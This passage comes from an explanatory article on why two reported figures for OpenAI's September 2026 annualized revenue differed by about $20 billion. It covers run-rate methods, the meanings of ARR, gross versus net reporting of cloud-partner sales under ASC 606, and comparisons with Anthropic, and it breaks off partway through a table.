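# The $20 Billion Gap in OpenAI's Reported Annualized Revenue

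## What was reported about OpenAI's revenue

On 29 September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, which scales up sales from a recent short period to a full year, was nearly $70 billion. On 8 October, the Financial Times put it at close to $50 billion. Both figures were for September. Most of the difference comes from how they count sales of OpenAI's products by other companies. The higher figure includes everything the customer pays, while the lower one includes only OpenAI's share.

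The gap is as large as OpenAI's entire annualized revenue at the start of 2026, which was $20 billion according to KSL's *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story. Investors treat annualized revenue at OpenAI and its main rival, Anthropic, as the clearest signal of demand for AI and use it to justify spending on data centers, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*.

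### The companies and the terms

OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to individuals and access to its AI models to businesses. Anthropic, founded in 2021, sells competing models called Claude and has done best among businesses. The investor Tunguz counts more than 11,900 Anthropic customers who each spend over $100,000 a year. Some customers of both companies buy through a cloud partner, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that sells an AI developer's models through its own cloud service.

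Neither company's shares traded publicly when the two figures appeared, so neither had to publish quarterly accounts. In June, OpenAI had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The public knew about its finances only from figures that the company announced or that leaked. In August, for instance, OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told staff in an internal message that annualized revenue had reached $40 billion. The message soon appeared in press reports, including Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026), which also drew on a conversation with an Anthropic investor.

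Leaks of this kind usually come from people with something at stake. Staff and investors own shares, and a company raising money wants to look as large as its rival. Earlier in 2026 The Verge, a technology news site, obtained an OpenAI memo in which the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, accused Anthropic of overstating its revenue. Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* attributed the episode to private companies disclosing so little about their methods that the metric is easy to attack. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* recommended treating figures that a company shares selectively with investors as "directional rather than definitive", which seems right for OpenAI's figures too.

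Annual recurring revenue, or ARR, originally meant the yearly value of contracts that a company expects customers to renew. AI companies and the reporters who cover them now often use the term for annualized revenue, which involves no contracts. Garfinkle (2025) wrote in *Let's talk about ARR* that what ARR measures "depends who is measuring".

Annualized revenue, also called the run rate, is loosely the last month's revenue multiplied by twelve, according to Martin Peers of the technology news site The Information. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI said it was bringing in $2 billion a month, which implies $24 billion annualized. Annualized revenue of $50 billion would mean a little over $4 billion of sales in September, and $70 billion would mean nearly $6 billion.

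Recognized revenue is the revenue a company has recorded for a past period under accounting rules. In the United States, those rules are the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), which do not define ARR. Reuters reported that recognized revenue for April to June 2026 was $6.7 billion at OpenAI and $11.5 billion at Anthropic.

The last two terms, gross and net reporting, apply to sales through partners. Under gross reporting, a company records the customer's whole payment as revenue and the partner's cut as an expense. Under net reporting, it records only the share it keeps. Anthropic uses gross reporting for sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI uses net reporting for certain partner sales.

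### From 29 September to 8 October

Bloomberg reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion at the end of July. *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'* (Dina, 2026) recounted that Bloomberg and The Information had reported OpenAI's passing $40 billion by mid-August. On 3 September, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) warned readers about comparing the two figures. Both companies annualized recent sales in roughly similar ways, but the biggest difference between the numbers was how they treated some sales through cloud partners. Readers therefore already had grounds to question the next figure when it appeared almost four weeks later.

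On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue (ARR) was "nearing $70 billion", citing unnamed sources familiar with the company's finances. Further down, Mills called the same number an "annualized revenue run rate", so the headline was using ARR in its newer, looser sense. The figure had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter in July. Revenue from businesses had more than doubled over the same period, and OpenAI had added more consumer revenue in the quarter than in all of 2025. Mills noted that Axios could not immediately learn what OpenAI was spending.

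The article compared this figure with Anthropic's roughly $65 billion from July but did not specify whether OpenAI's figure counted partners' sales in full. A reader could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had grown from about $40 billion in mid-August to more than Anthropic's July figure by the end of September. The Next Web repeated the number on 1 October, citing Axios, and Reuters also reported it.

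On 8 October the Financial Times reported the lower figure, annualized revenue of close to $50 billion at the end of September. It cited documents that OpenAI's financial backers had received while the company was negotiating a new round of private funding. Reuters credited the Financial Times with the first report and had its own source for the figure. Technology shares, already down that day, fell further.

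Wheatley (2026), in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*, cites a source who said company officials gave the $50 billion figure in an investor presentation. The officials also reported that the run rate grew 77% during the third quarter and that its enterprise part grew 107%. Mills's sources had put these growth rates at more than 70% and more than 100%. The two stories therefore agreed on OpenAI's growth but differed by more than a quarter on its revenue, as one would expect if the method of counting had changed and the business had not.

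Similar explanations appeared within hours. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) cites sources who said the higher number was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue because investors wanted a figure calculated by Anthropic's method. A person familiar with the matter similarly told CNBC that the earlier number counted gross revenue from OpenAI's partnerships. Hürriyet Daily News, relaying CNBC, gave the chipmaker Nvidia as an example of such a partner. Axios and Reuters both referred to cloud partners, which fits the accounting better because the known difference between OpenAI's method and Anthropic's concerns cloud sales.

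CNBC reported the earlier figure as $68 billion, and Axios reported it as nearly $70 billion. These are almost certainly the same number rounded differently, and they put the gap between $18 billion and $20 billion. The gap cannot be stated more precisely because the lower figure is also rounded. Reuters reported it as almost $50 billion, The Information as approaching $50 billion, and Axios as $50 billion. Wheatley wrongly placed the first reports of $68 billion two months before October; the figure reported at that time was about $40 billion.

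The next day, 9 October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had told investors in the funding talks that it expected its annualized revenue to reach or exceed $70 billion by the end of the year. This forecast for December is easy to confuse with Axios's $70 billion figure, which described September. The forecast soon looked doubtful, because annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B*.

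### Where the higher figure came from

The outlets mostly agree that the higher figure existed because somebody wanted to compare OpenAI with Anthropic, but they disagree on who that was. This section includes the accounts from the Financial Times, CNN and The Information, which Dina collected, along with those from Reuters and Axios.

| Outlet | Origin of the higher figure |
|---|---|
| Financial Times | OpenAI's own investors, trying to produce a direct comparison with Anthropic |
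| CNN | Not OpenAI, according to a source familiar with the documents |
| The Information | One unnamed investor's estimate, made after OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said that the run rate had grown 70% from the end of June to the end of September |
| Reuters, on KSL | OpenAI, which indicated a figure approaching $70 billion to investors at a separate event |
| Axios, by Mills | Information shared with investors, who had shown an interest in a like-for-like figure |

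Reuters's report conflicts with the first three. Axios's wording is compatible with either side, because "information shared with investors" doesn't specify who shared the information or who grossed up the figure.

The Information's account is the most specific, and it may explain how the others fit together. If Friar gave investors a growth rate but no total, an investor who knew the $40 billion figure from August could have added 70% and gotten $68 billion, the number CNBC reported. No outlet reported that anyone did this calculation, and it would have been wrong, because the 70% growth was measured from the end of June, and part of it had already happened by mid-August, the date of the $40 billion figure. The $40 billion was also a poor base because, according to a person with knowledge of the figure who spoke to The Information, it included revenue from Microsoft's sales of OpenAI's models,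 which OpenAI had stopped receiving around April. Still, the match is close enough to take this explanation seriously. It would also account for how one source could hear "OpenAI indicated nearly $70 billion" in a presentation where another heard only a percentage.

However, Reuters stated that the company itself had indicated the figure. The Information reported that OpenAI did not dispute the earlier reports, even though their number was some $20 billion above the one in the company's own documents and circulated widely for nine days. That does not fit well with the idea of a stray estimate, but silence is weak evidence. OpenAI also declined to comment to Bloomberg about the year-end forecast and did not respond to Reuters about the lower figure, so it may simply not have been commenting on revenue to anyone.

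By 8 October the higher figure had become an embarrassment, so anyone close to OpenAI had a reason to say it came from somewhere else. The reports from five outlets also cannot be counted as five independent accounts, because they all rely on unnamed sources, and some of these may well be the same people talking to several reporters on one afternoon. The safest reading is that the higher figure was based on something OpenAI told its investors. It remains unsettled whether the company stated the total or an investor calculated it.

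How far one can trust the number depends on who produced it. If OpenAI did, its finance staff presumably had the partners' sales figures, and $68 billion is a usable estimate of OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's accounting method. If an investor calculated it from a growth rate and an old total, it may not measure gross revenue at all, and it is much less certain that the two figures differ only in accounting.

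### Questions to put to such a figure

It is worth asking who produced a leaked revenue figure and for whom, but outsiders often cannot find out, as OpenAI's case illustrates. Other questions depend less on the goodwill of anonymous sources, and are best asked in the following order because an early error carries through to later steps.

1. How did someone arrive at an annual figure? It matters which period they scaled up, whether that period was typical, and whether the revenue in it is likely to recur.
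2. Whose sales does it include? A figure that counts partners' sales in full cannot stand beside one that counts only the company's share.
3. Does it fit the other numbers reported for the same company, such as its quarterly revenue, its earlier run rates and its stated growth?
4. What does it do to the valuation? Investors often judge a company's price as a multiple of its revenue, so a smaller revenue figure makes the same price look steeper.
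5. What does it say about demand? Customers pay the same amount whichever way the seller books it, and a lower figure may or may not mean that they are buying less than people thought.
6. Which of the answers rest on documents, which on unnamed sources, and which on inference?

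## Find out how the annual figure was made

OpenAI's two September figures, $50 billion and $70 billion, were both scaled up from sales over a period much shorter than a year. When they came out, the company had never sold even $50 billion in a year. Annualizing revenue means picking a period, deciding which revenue from that period to include, and multiplying. Two companies can make sensible choices at every step and still get results that differ by billions of dollars.

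### Period, revenue and multiplier

The period used to calculate an annual figure can be a quarter, a month or even a single day, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The choice matters for a fast-growing company because a longer period reaches back to when sales were smaller. Anthropic took in $4.8 billion from January to March 2026, according to Kwok's Reuters Breakingviews column, *Anthropic's turbo-growth is only half the AI story*. Four times that is $19.2 billion. Yet on 6 April the company announced a run rate above $30 billion, according to a blog post by the software developer Willison (2026). Both figures can be right because Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and $19.2 billion is roughly halfway between that and $30 billion.

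When an annual figure is one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, it also depends on the length of the month. A business with identical sales every day takes in 11% more in March than in February, because March has three more days, so the annual figure based on March is also 11% higher.

The next choice is which revenue to include. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists four lines of business: consumer subscriptions, enterprise offerings, pay-by-use access to models, and advertising. A person who pays for ChatGPT every month will probably pay again next month. A business that pays by use may double its bill or stop using the model, and an advertiser spends more when it has something to promote. Multiplying their combined revenue to get an annual figure treats all four as equally likely to continue.

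*Anthropic's S-1*, published by the investment platform Augment, notes that companies usually annualize recent revenue but sometimes annualize recent bookings, meaning orders that customers have signed. Suppose a customer signs a one-year contract for $1.2 million. The seller earns $100,000 of revenue a month from it, which annualizes to $1.2 million. If the seller instead annualizes its bookings for the month of signing, it multiplies the full $1.2 million by twelve and gets $14.4 million.

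The choice between gross and net reporting of partners' sales also belongs to this step.

Multiplying a monthly figure by twelve also multiplies any error in it by twelve. In early spring, The Information relayed a figure of $2 billion a month from OpenAI, which comes to $24 billion a year. But the company had already passed $25 billion by the end of February, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualised revenue*. Sales had probably not shrunk in between. Revenue of $25 billion a year is $2.08 billion a month, which most people would round to $2 billion, and that rounding takes $1 billion off the annual figure.

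A billing fault can do the same. InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI undercharged users of its GPT-6.2 models from their release on 17 November until it fixed a bug on 25 November. If the bug cost OpenAI a hypothetical $100 million, it would lower a run rate based on November by $1.2 billion, even though OpenAI had already fixed it.

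### Contracts that renew

Annual recurring revenue in its older sense avoids most of these problems because it is based on contracts. Maddox (2026), in *“ARR” stands for “Fraud”*, an angry essay about the newer usage, describes the older measure as close to a gold standard for startups. It excluded one-time charges such as consulting or setup fees. Monthly recurring revenue was slightly weaker evidence because a customer could leave in any month.

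Suppose a software company has 100 customers on yearly contracts of $120,000 each. Its ARR in the older sense is $12 million. In December it earns $1 million from those contracts and $2 million for installing its software at a few large customers. Multiplying that month's $3 million by twelve gives $36 million. A reader who takes "ARR of $36 million" in the older sense will think the company has three times as much contracted business as it does.

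Maddox argues that founders reused the initials ARR on purpose, to borrow the older measure's reputation. Motive is hard to establish, and some reporters and founders surely use the term loosely out of habit. But the confusion always makes the company look better, because annualized revenue includes sales that no contract secures, and those sales are a large part of AI companies' business. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* lists what investors would want to learn from Anthropic's stock market filing, including how much usage customers have committed to by contract. Investors could have learned that from ARR in the older sense, but they can't learn it from a run rate.

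### OpenAI's method and Anthropic's

OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates its run rate, but *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) described the method in early December 2026, citing reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI takes the revenue from active subscriptions in a given period, such as a month or a quarter, and adds a projection, based on recent data, of what a year of customers' usage will bring in.

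The word "projection" could refer to two different calculations. Suppose customers who pay by usage spent $1 billion last month, and their spending has been growing by 5% a month. Multiplying last month's spending by twelve gives $12 billion. Assuming the growth continues for the next twelve months gives $16.7 billion, which is a forecast rather than a measure of the current pace.

It seems more likely that OpenAI simply multiplied its monthly revenue by twelve. In early 2026, $2 billion a month came to $24 billion a year, and rounding could explain the difference from the $25 billion annualized figure. If OpenAI had been adding expected growth, the annualized figure should have been well above $24 billion. But the company could have changed its method since then.

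Anthropic's formula is more precise. Willison (2026) quotes it from Kwok, who attributed it to a person familiar with the matter. For customers who pay by use, Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of sales by 13. For subscriptions, it multiplies a month's revenue by 12. It then adds the two.

The window is presumably 28 days because that is exactly four weeks, so every window contains the same number of weekends, when offices use less AI. Thirteen windows also cover 364 days, nearly a full year.

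If a company had $4 billion of usage revenue in 28 days and $500 million of monthly subscriptions (invented but plausible numbers), its annual figure would be 13 × $4 billion + 12 × $0.5 billion, or $58 billion. If it multiplied a 30-day month by twelve instead, the same daily pace would give $4.29 billion of usage revenue for the month and an annual total of $57.4 billion, about 1% less. So if OpenAI's projection is a plain multiplication, the way each company scales up its sales explains almost none of a gap of $18 billion to $20 billion.

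### Two correct figures for 2025

OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, according to RTÉ, citing The Information. Its recognized revenue for 2025 was about $13.07 billion. A reader who sees both numbers described as OpenAI's revenue in 2025 could easily conclude that one is false.

Growth is enough to explain the difference. The larger number is the annualized pace at the end of December, while the smaller one is the total for all twelve months, most of which were much weaker than December. Morningstar, in an article from earlier in 2026, put OpenAI's annualized revenue a year before at about $6 billion. If that was the level in January 2025, sales were $0.5 billion that month, compared with $1.78 billion in December. To check whether growth between those two months fits the size of the gap, the table fills in the months between in two simple ways and adds them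 up by quarter.

| 2025, in billions of dollars | Sales rise by the same amount each month | Sales rise by the same percentage each month |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | 1.85 | 1.69 |
| April to June | 2.90 | 2.39 |
| July to September | 3.95 | 3.38 |
| October to December | 5.00 | 4.79 |
| Whole year | about 13.7 | about 12.3 |

The actual $13.07 billion lies between the two totals. OpenAI's sales surely followed neither path exactly, and both the $6 billion figure and its date are approximate. Still, a company whose annualized revenue rose from $6 billion to $21.4 billion over the year should have recorded about $13 billion in revenue, without any accounting manipulation.

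The ratio between the two numbers therefore mostly reflects growth. A company whose sales stay level all year has a run rate equal to its recognized revenue. OpenAI's run rate was 1.6 times its revenue for 2025 because its sales had more than tripled.

### The Cyber Monday figure

OpenAI's advertising business shows how much a short measurement period can distort an annualized figure. On 31 August 2026, the company announced that ads in ChatGPT had reached an annualized $1 billion, less than 200 days after launch. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, told an industry event in early December that the figure had been $2 billion before the holidays and had risen to $3 billion after Cyber Monday. According to InternetUA, she warned against reading too much into the $3 billion figure because OpenAI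 had extrapolated it from that one peak day. Both outlets are small and neither published a transcript, so Friar's exact words are uncertain, but the arithmetic is consistent with their accounts.

Cyber Monday, 30 November, was far from a typical day. Americans spent $15.6 billion online, more than on any other day on record, according to Adobe data in *Cyber Monday online shopping hits record $15.6B* (Revell, 2026). Retailers compete for advertising space to reach those shoppers, and most spend less on it once the sales end.

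An annual $3 billion is about $8.2 million a day, and $2 billion is about $5.5 million. The extra $1 billion in the headline came from roughly $2.7 million of additional advertising revenue on a single day. If OpenAI had annualized the whole of November, the same $2.7 million would have added about $33 million.

The run rate is also a poor guide to what OpenAI will earn from ads in 2026. In May, executives were aiming for $2.5 billion over the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). A run rate of $3 billion doesn't mean they will meet that target. Suppose that ads brought in money at an annual pace of $1 billion from their launch through August, $2 billion from September through November, and $3 billion throughout December. The total for the year would be about $1.3 billion, roughly half the target, and the true figure is probably lower because sales took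 months to reach each of those levels.

Maddox calls the $3 billion figure fraud, pointing out that anyone at OpenAI who repeated it on the Wednesday already had Tuesday's sales and knew whether the pace had held. The objection to the number is sound, but the accusation goes too far if Friar explained where it came from, because listeners who know that a figure rests on one day can discount it themselves. Maddox also reproduces a social media post alleging that OpenAI first gave the $3 billion figure to the Wall Street Journal and only later revealed its basis, which would make the accusation stronger if true.

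None of this had much effect on OpenAI's total. Even taken at face value, the additional $1 billion is only 2% of $50 billion.

### What the rules cover

Under GAAP, a US company records revenue as it delivers what the customer paid for. If a customer pays $240 in January for a year of service, the company records $20 of revenue each month, and an auditor can check the entries against contracts and payments. GAAP does not define ARR or run rate, so an auditor has no such standard for checking those figures.

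Speaking about the two AI companies' ARR, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Morningstar that "neither is reporting on a basis that would survive a Big Four audit", meaning an audit by one of the four largest accounting firms. Both companies could still be following GAAP to the letter in their financial statements, which don't include a run rate, even if they calculated ARR by multiplying their best month by twelve.

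Listed companies have somewhat less freedom. In January 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, issued guidance on performance metrics that companies include in the management commentary of their filings. A company that uses such a metric should define it and explain how it is calculated, why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. If the company changes the method, it should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and its effects. The guidance does not prescribe a formula, so a listed company could annualize its Cyber Monday revenue if it clearly explained that it had done so.

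The guidance's request to explain a change of method applies to filings, but OpenAI's figures reached the public through leaks from private presentations. The request would have applied directly if OpenAI had been a listed company that published $68 billion in one filing and $50 billion in the next.

The laws against fraud apply whenever a company sells shares, even privately. HeadSpin, a private California company, sold tools for testing mobile apps. In August 2021 the SEC charged its co-founder and former chief executive, Manish Lachwani, with defrauding investors of $80 million by inflating the company's key financial figures. Federal prosecutors also brought a criminal case, alleging that Lachwani had employees count revenue from companies that had only made inquiries, from former customers, and from existing customers who were paying far less than HeadSpin reported. After an internal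 investigation, HeadSpin's board cut the company's valuation from $1.1 billion to $300 million. Lachwani pleaded guilty in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison the following year.

Lachwani reported revenue that did not exist, and nobody has credibly alleged this about OpenAI's September figures. Customers apparently paid the larger amount, and the dispute is over how much of it belongs to OpenAI. An investor could still have a grievance if someone presented the higher figure without explaining its basis, but the investor would have to prove a misleading omission, which is much harder than proving that customers were invented.

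### Is it a fair measure?

The best argument for annualized revenue is that the last full year's revenue is badly out of date for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, about fourteen times the $1.16 billion of a year earlier. Anthropic's run rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, after a year of rapid growth, so its revenue for the whole of 2025 must have been lower. An investor who relied on the 2025 figure in July 2026 would have seen less than a seventh of the company's current annual pace of $65 billion.

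That pace also proved realistic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue for July to September was $16.8 billion, a rate of about $67 billion a year. OpenAI's run rate at the end of 2025 was $21.4 billion, well below the roughly $35 billion in revenue the company has since projected for 2026, according to EconoTimes. As long as sales keep rising, a run rate will be higher than revenue for the past year and lower than revenue for the next.

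Willison defends Anthropic's run rates against people who dismissed them because they came from the company itself. Anthropic had published them when announcing investments, and lying to people who had just put in $65 billion would be securities fraud. The company also knew that its stock market filing would soon expose any made-up figures. This argument is persuasive about whether the sales were real, but less reassuring about how they were presented, because a company can choose a favorable period to annualize without lying.

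Critics worry more about whether the sales will continue. Kwok accepts that Anthropic's growth was extraordinary but warns that it would be dangerous to infer that the demand will last, especially with early signs that companies were tiring of AI. An anecdote in Willison's post shows why some of this revenue may not last. An AI consultant told Axios that a client had spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month after failing to set usage limits for its employees. Willison jokingly multiplied this by twelve and got an extra $6 billion of run rate. Anthropic's own formula would make it $6.5 billion if the whole bill fell within one 28-day window, which is more than a tenth of the $47 billion the company announced in May. The story is secondhand and anonymous, and Anthropic may have forgiven part of the bill. But a customer who makes that mistake will set a limit the next month, and the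 formula doesn't account for that.

A company's control over the window matters less if it always uses the same method. Anthropic always uses 28 days, so it has little room to pick a flattering period, although it can still choose when to announce a figure. OpenAI has apparently used a single day for advertising and a month or a quarter for subscriptions. Maddox observes that Anthropic seems to have stopped using ARR since its shares began trading in November, and takes this as a sign that the metric could not withstand legal scrutiny. A more ordinary explanation is that a listed company publishes its actual revenue every quarter and has less need for a substitute. Anthropic has gone only a few weeks without using ARR, which is weak evidence for either explanation.

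Annualized revenue is a fair measure of how fast money is coming in now, provided that the company states the window it used and the window is at least a month long. It is a poor predictor of revenue over the next year, which is usually what people want to know when they use it to justify a valuation. A simple test is to wait and see whether the pace holds. OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, so September was probably not an outlier, but investors who had assumed that the third quarter's growth would continue were already wrong by then.

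## Check whose sales are counted

When a business buys access to an AI model through Amazon or Microsoft, both the developer and the cloud partner have some claim to the payment, because the developer made the model and the cloud partner brought in the customer, sent the bill and kept a cut. Annualizing methods explain almost none of the gap between OpenAI's two September figures, so most of it must come from payments like these.

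GAAP has a rule for such sales. The rule does not cover run rates, but OpenAI and Anthropic both appear to count these sales in their run rates the same way they do in their accounts.

### The principal and agent test

Under ASC 606, the US revenue standard, when several companies are involved in a sale, each must determine whether it is the principal, which provides the product to the customer, or an agent, which arranges for another company to provide it. A principal reports revenue gross, and an agent reports it net.

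An accountant identifies exactly what the customer is buying, then tests whether the company controlled it before the customer got it. Control means being able to direct how a product is used and to receive most of the benefit from it. A supermarket is a principal because it controls the bread on its shelves until a shopper buys it. A travel agent who books a seat on a plane never controls the flight, so the agent reports only the commission.

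Control is harder to see in a service than in a physical product, so the standard lists three indicators. A company is more likely to be the principal if it is mainly responsible for delivering what the customer bought, if it bears inventory risk (it loses money on whatever goes unsold), and if it is free to set the price. No single indicator is decisive, and accountants don't simply count how many are met. Older guidance also considered who loses money when a customer fails to pay, but the standard no longer includes that in its list.

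The coupon company Groupon cut its reported 2010 revenue by more than half when it stopped counting the merchants' share of its sales. When it filed to go public in June 2011, it reported revenue of $713 million. That included everything customers had paid for vouchers, although Groupon passed much of the money on to the restaurants and shops that accepted them. In September, after questions from the SEC, Groupon switched to counting only its own share, which was $313 million. Its loss for the year stayed the same. This was before ASC 606, but the earlier guidance also distinguished principals from agents.

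Honest accountants can disagree about a case. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor who writes the newsletter The Dig, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. The outcome depends on their contracts with customers and the arguments they make to the SEC.

### A $100 sale through a cloud partner

In McKenna's example, a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider. The table adds a $16 cut for the partner, close to what Anthropic reportedly paid in 2025, and an invented $50 cost for running the model.

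| | Gross reporting | Net reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Cost of running the model | $50 | $50 |
| Gross profit | $50 | $34 |
| Partner's cut, as an expense | $16 | none |
| Operating profit | $34 | $34 |
| Gross margin | 50% | 40% |
| Operating margin | 34% | 40% |

The customer pays $100 and the developer ends up with $34 either way. Only the revenue line and the percentages change. Gross reporting makes the operating margin look worse, because the same profit is a smaller share of a larger revenue. It makes the gross margin look better as long as the company treats the partner's cut as a selling cost, which is subtracted after gross profit.

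Anthropic's results show the same effect. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026, or 4.3% of revenue. Subtracting roughly $2.7 billion of partner fees from both revenue and expenses leaves the loss unchanged but raises it to 5.1% of revenue. Anthropic's spending on computing was 48% of revenue in the second quarter. If partner fees were the same share of revenue in that quarter as in the full half-year, computing would have been about 58% of revenue under net reporting. Investors therefore have to adjust for the accounting before comparing the two companies' computing costs as a share of revenue.

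### Anthropic's case for gross reporting

Anthropic told Reuters in June that it reports gross revenue because it is the principal in these transactions. Reuters later obtained a confidential draft of the company's prospectus, the document investors receive before a public share sale. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋* (龙, 2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, reports that Anthropic counts the full value of sales through cloud marketplaces because it sets the prices and delivers the service. Those are two of the three indicators in ASC 606 that a company is the principal.

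Inventory risk, the risk of being left with unsold goods, is harder to apply because Anthropic holds no stock. The nearest equivalent is computing capacity that it must pay for whether or not customers use it. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had $54.6 billion of hosting and computing commitments that it could not cancel. The comparison is loose because the capacity also serves customers who buy directly, and Anthropic uses some of it to develop new models.

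The contracts also support Anthropic's case, since it signs them directly with customers even when a cloud partner handles the billing. Amazon and Google were responsible for collecting 60% of the $909 million that customers owed Anthropic at the end of 2025, up from 42% a year earlier. Collecting the money makes them look more like sellers, but it doesn't necessarily mean they control the service.

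Anthropic's case for being the principal is weakest on delivery, because Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power. A customer who buys Claude through Amazon may well be using it on Amazon's machines. If Amazon also promised in its own name that the service would work, it would have a fair claim to be the principal instead. The contract terms that would settle this are not public.

An auditor must nevertheless have accepted Anthropic's gross reporting for 2025, because SEC rules require a company that is going public to include audited annual accounts in its filing. The SEC also reviewed the filing and let the listing go ahead, but the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the usual warning that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

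Letters between Anthropic and the SEC should eventually show how hard the SEC pressed on this point. The SEC publishes such letters no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. Anthropic was still amending its registration on 17 November (*Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), so the letters cannot appear before mid-December.

### How much Anthropic sells through partners, and what they keep

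Anthropic made 11% of its sales through Amazon and Google in 2023, 32% in 2024 and 47%, or about $2.16 billion, in 2025. McEachran (2026), in *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, puts the share at 48% for January to September 2026, but probably meant January to June, because the prospectus contained results only up to June.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the two companies about $351 million in 2025, or 16 cents for every dollar of sales through their platforms. Anthropic records these payments as an expense under "sales, marketing and partnerships". Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* describes the same treatment for sales through Microsoft's cloud, Azure.

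The fees grew much faster than revenue in 2026. Most of the rise in that expense heading came from "a $2.7 billion increase in fees paid to channel partners", according to the prospectus as quoted in *Anthropic Spends $2.7 Billion On Channel Partners Ahead Of IPO* (Haranas, 2026). The increase is from the first half of 2025, when the whole heading came to $120 million. Partner fees for the first half of 2026 were therefore between $2.7 billion and about $2.8 billion, or roughly 17% of Anthropic's total revenue.

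If 48% of the half-year's revenue came through cloud partners, they sold about $7.8 billion of Anthropic's services. Fees of $2.7 billion on those sales would be 35 cents per dollar, more than twice the rate for 2025. There are at least three possible reasons for the jump:

- "Channel partners" may include consultancies and other firms that bring in customers without running a cloud.
- The 48% may leave out sales through Microsoft, which signed a cloud agreement with Anthropic only in November 2025. The fees would then cover more sales than the calculation assumes.
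- The cloud companies may receive a share of the profit on each sale. Anthropic's computing costs fell sharply relative to revenue between early 2025 and mid-2026, which would have left more profit to share.

Other partners probably can't explain all of it. At 16 cents per dollar, the cloud companies' fees would have been about $1.25 billion, and other kinds of partners would have had to collect more than that. The cloud companies' cut has probably risen, but it is uncertain by how much.

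### OpenAI's terms with Microsoft and Amazon

OpenAI regards net revenue as the more accurate measure. It has published no accounts that explain why, but its history with Microsoft suggests a reason. Microsoft has a license to OpenAI's technology and sells OpenAI's models as its own Azure service. If Microsoft runs the service, sets the price and is responsible to the customer, Microsoft is the principal. OpenAI's revenue from those sales is what Microsoft pays for the license, regardless of how much customers spend.

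So the two companies could apply the same rule correctly and get opposite results. Mills reports that both comply with GAAP.

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its own revenue, and Microsoft used to pay OpenAI a share of what Azure customers spent on OpenAI's models. The two payments are easy to confuse. Press reports from 2025 put both shares at about 20%.

The two companies renegotiated in April 2026. Rolfes (2026) reports in *An Eye on OpenAI*, a PitchBook research note, that OpenAI's payment rate stays at 20%, but its total payments through 2030 cannot exceed $38 billion. Without the cap, OpenAI might have paid between $108 billion and $135 billion, based on its own revenue projections. Rolfes expects it to reach the cap around 2028. The terms after 2030 are not public.

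The payments in the other direction stopped around April, according to The Information's source, presumably because of the new terms. This inference rests on one anonymous source and a matching date, but it greatly affects what the higher September figure could mean.

The April agreement also lets OpenAI sell its models through any cloud provider, though Azure still gets new models first. OpenAI was already preparing to sell through Amazon, which had announced plans to invest up to $50 billion in it. Dresser told staff that demand through Amazon's cloud was staggering. Nobody has reported how OpenAI accounts for those sales. If its contract with Amazon resembles Anthropic's, OpenAI may be the principal and already record the full amount, in which case these sales are included in the $50 billion revenue figure and don't add to the gap.

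### What the gap implies about partners

The reported figures can show roughly what terms OpenAI's partners would need to have. The calculation here is the author's own and assumes that partner sales account for the whole gap. Call the amount that customers spend through partners *G*, and the share of it that OpenAI keeps *s*. A gross figure includes all of *G*, while a net figure includes only *s* × *G*. The gap between them is therefore:

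gap = (1 − *s*) × *G*

CNBC reported the higher figure as $68 billion, which makes the gap $18 billion. Partner sales (*G*) cannot exceed that gross total, so partners must keep at least 18/68 of *G*, or about 26%. Even that minimum assumes OpenAI sells nothing directly. The table shows what other shares would require, in billions of dollars a year.

| Share OpenAI keeps | Sales through partners | OpenAI's direct sales |
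|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0 | 50.0 |
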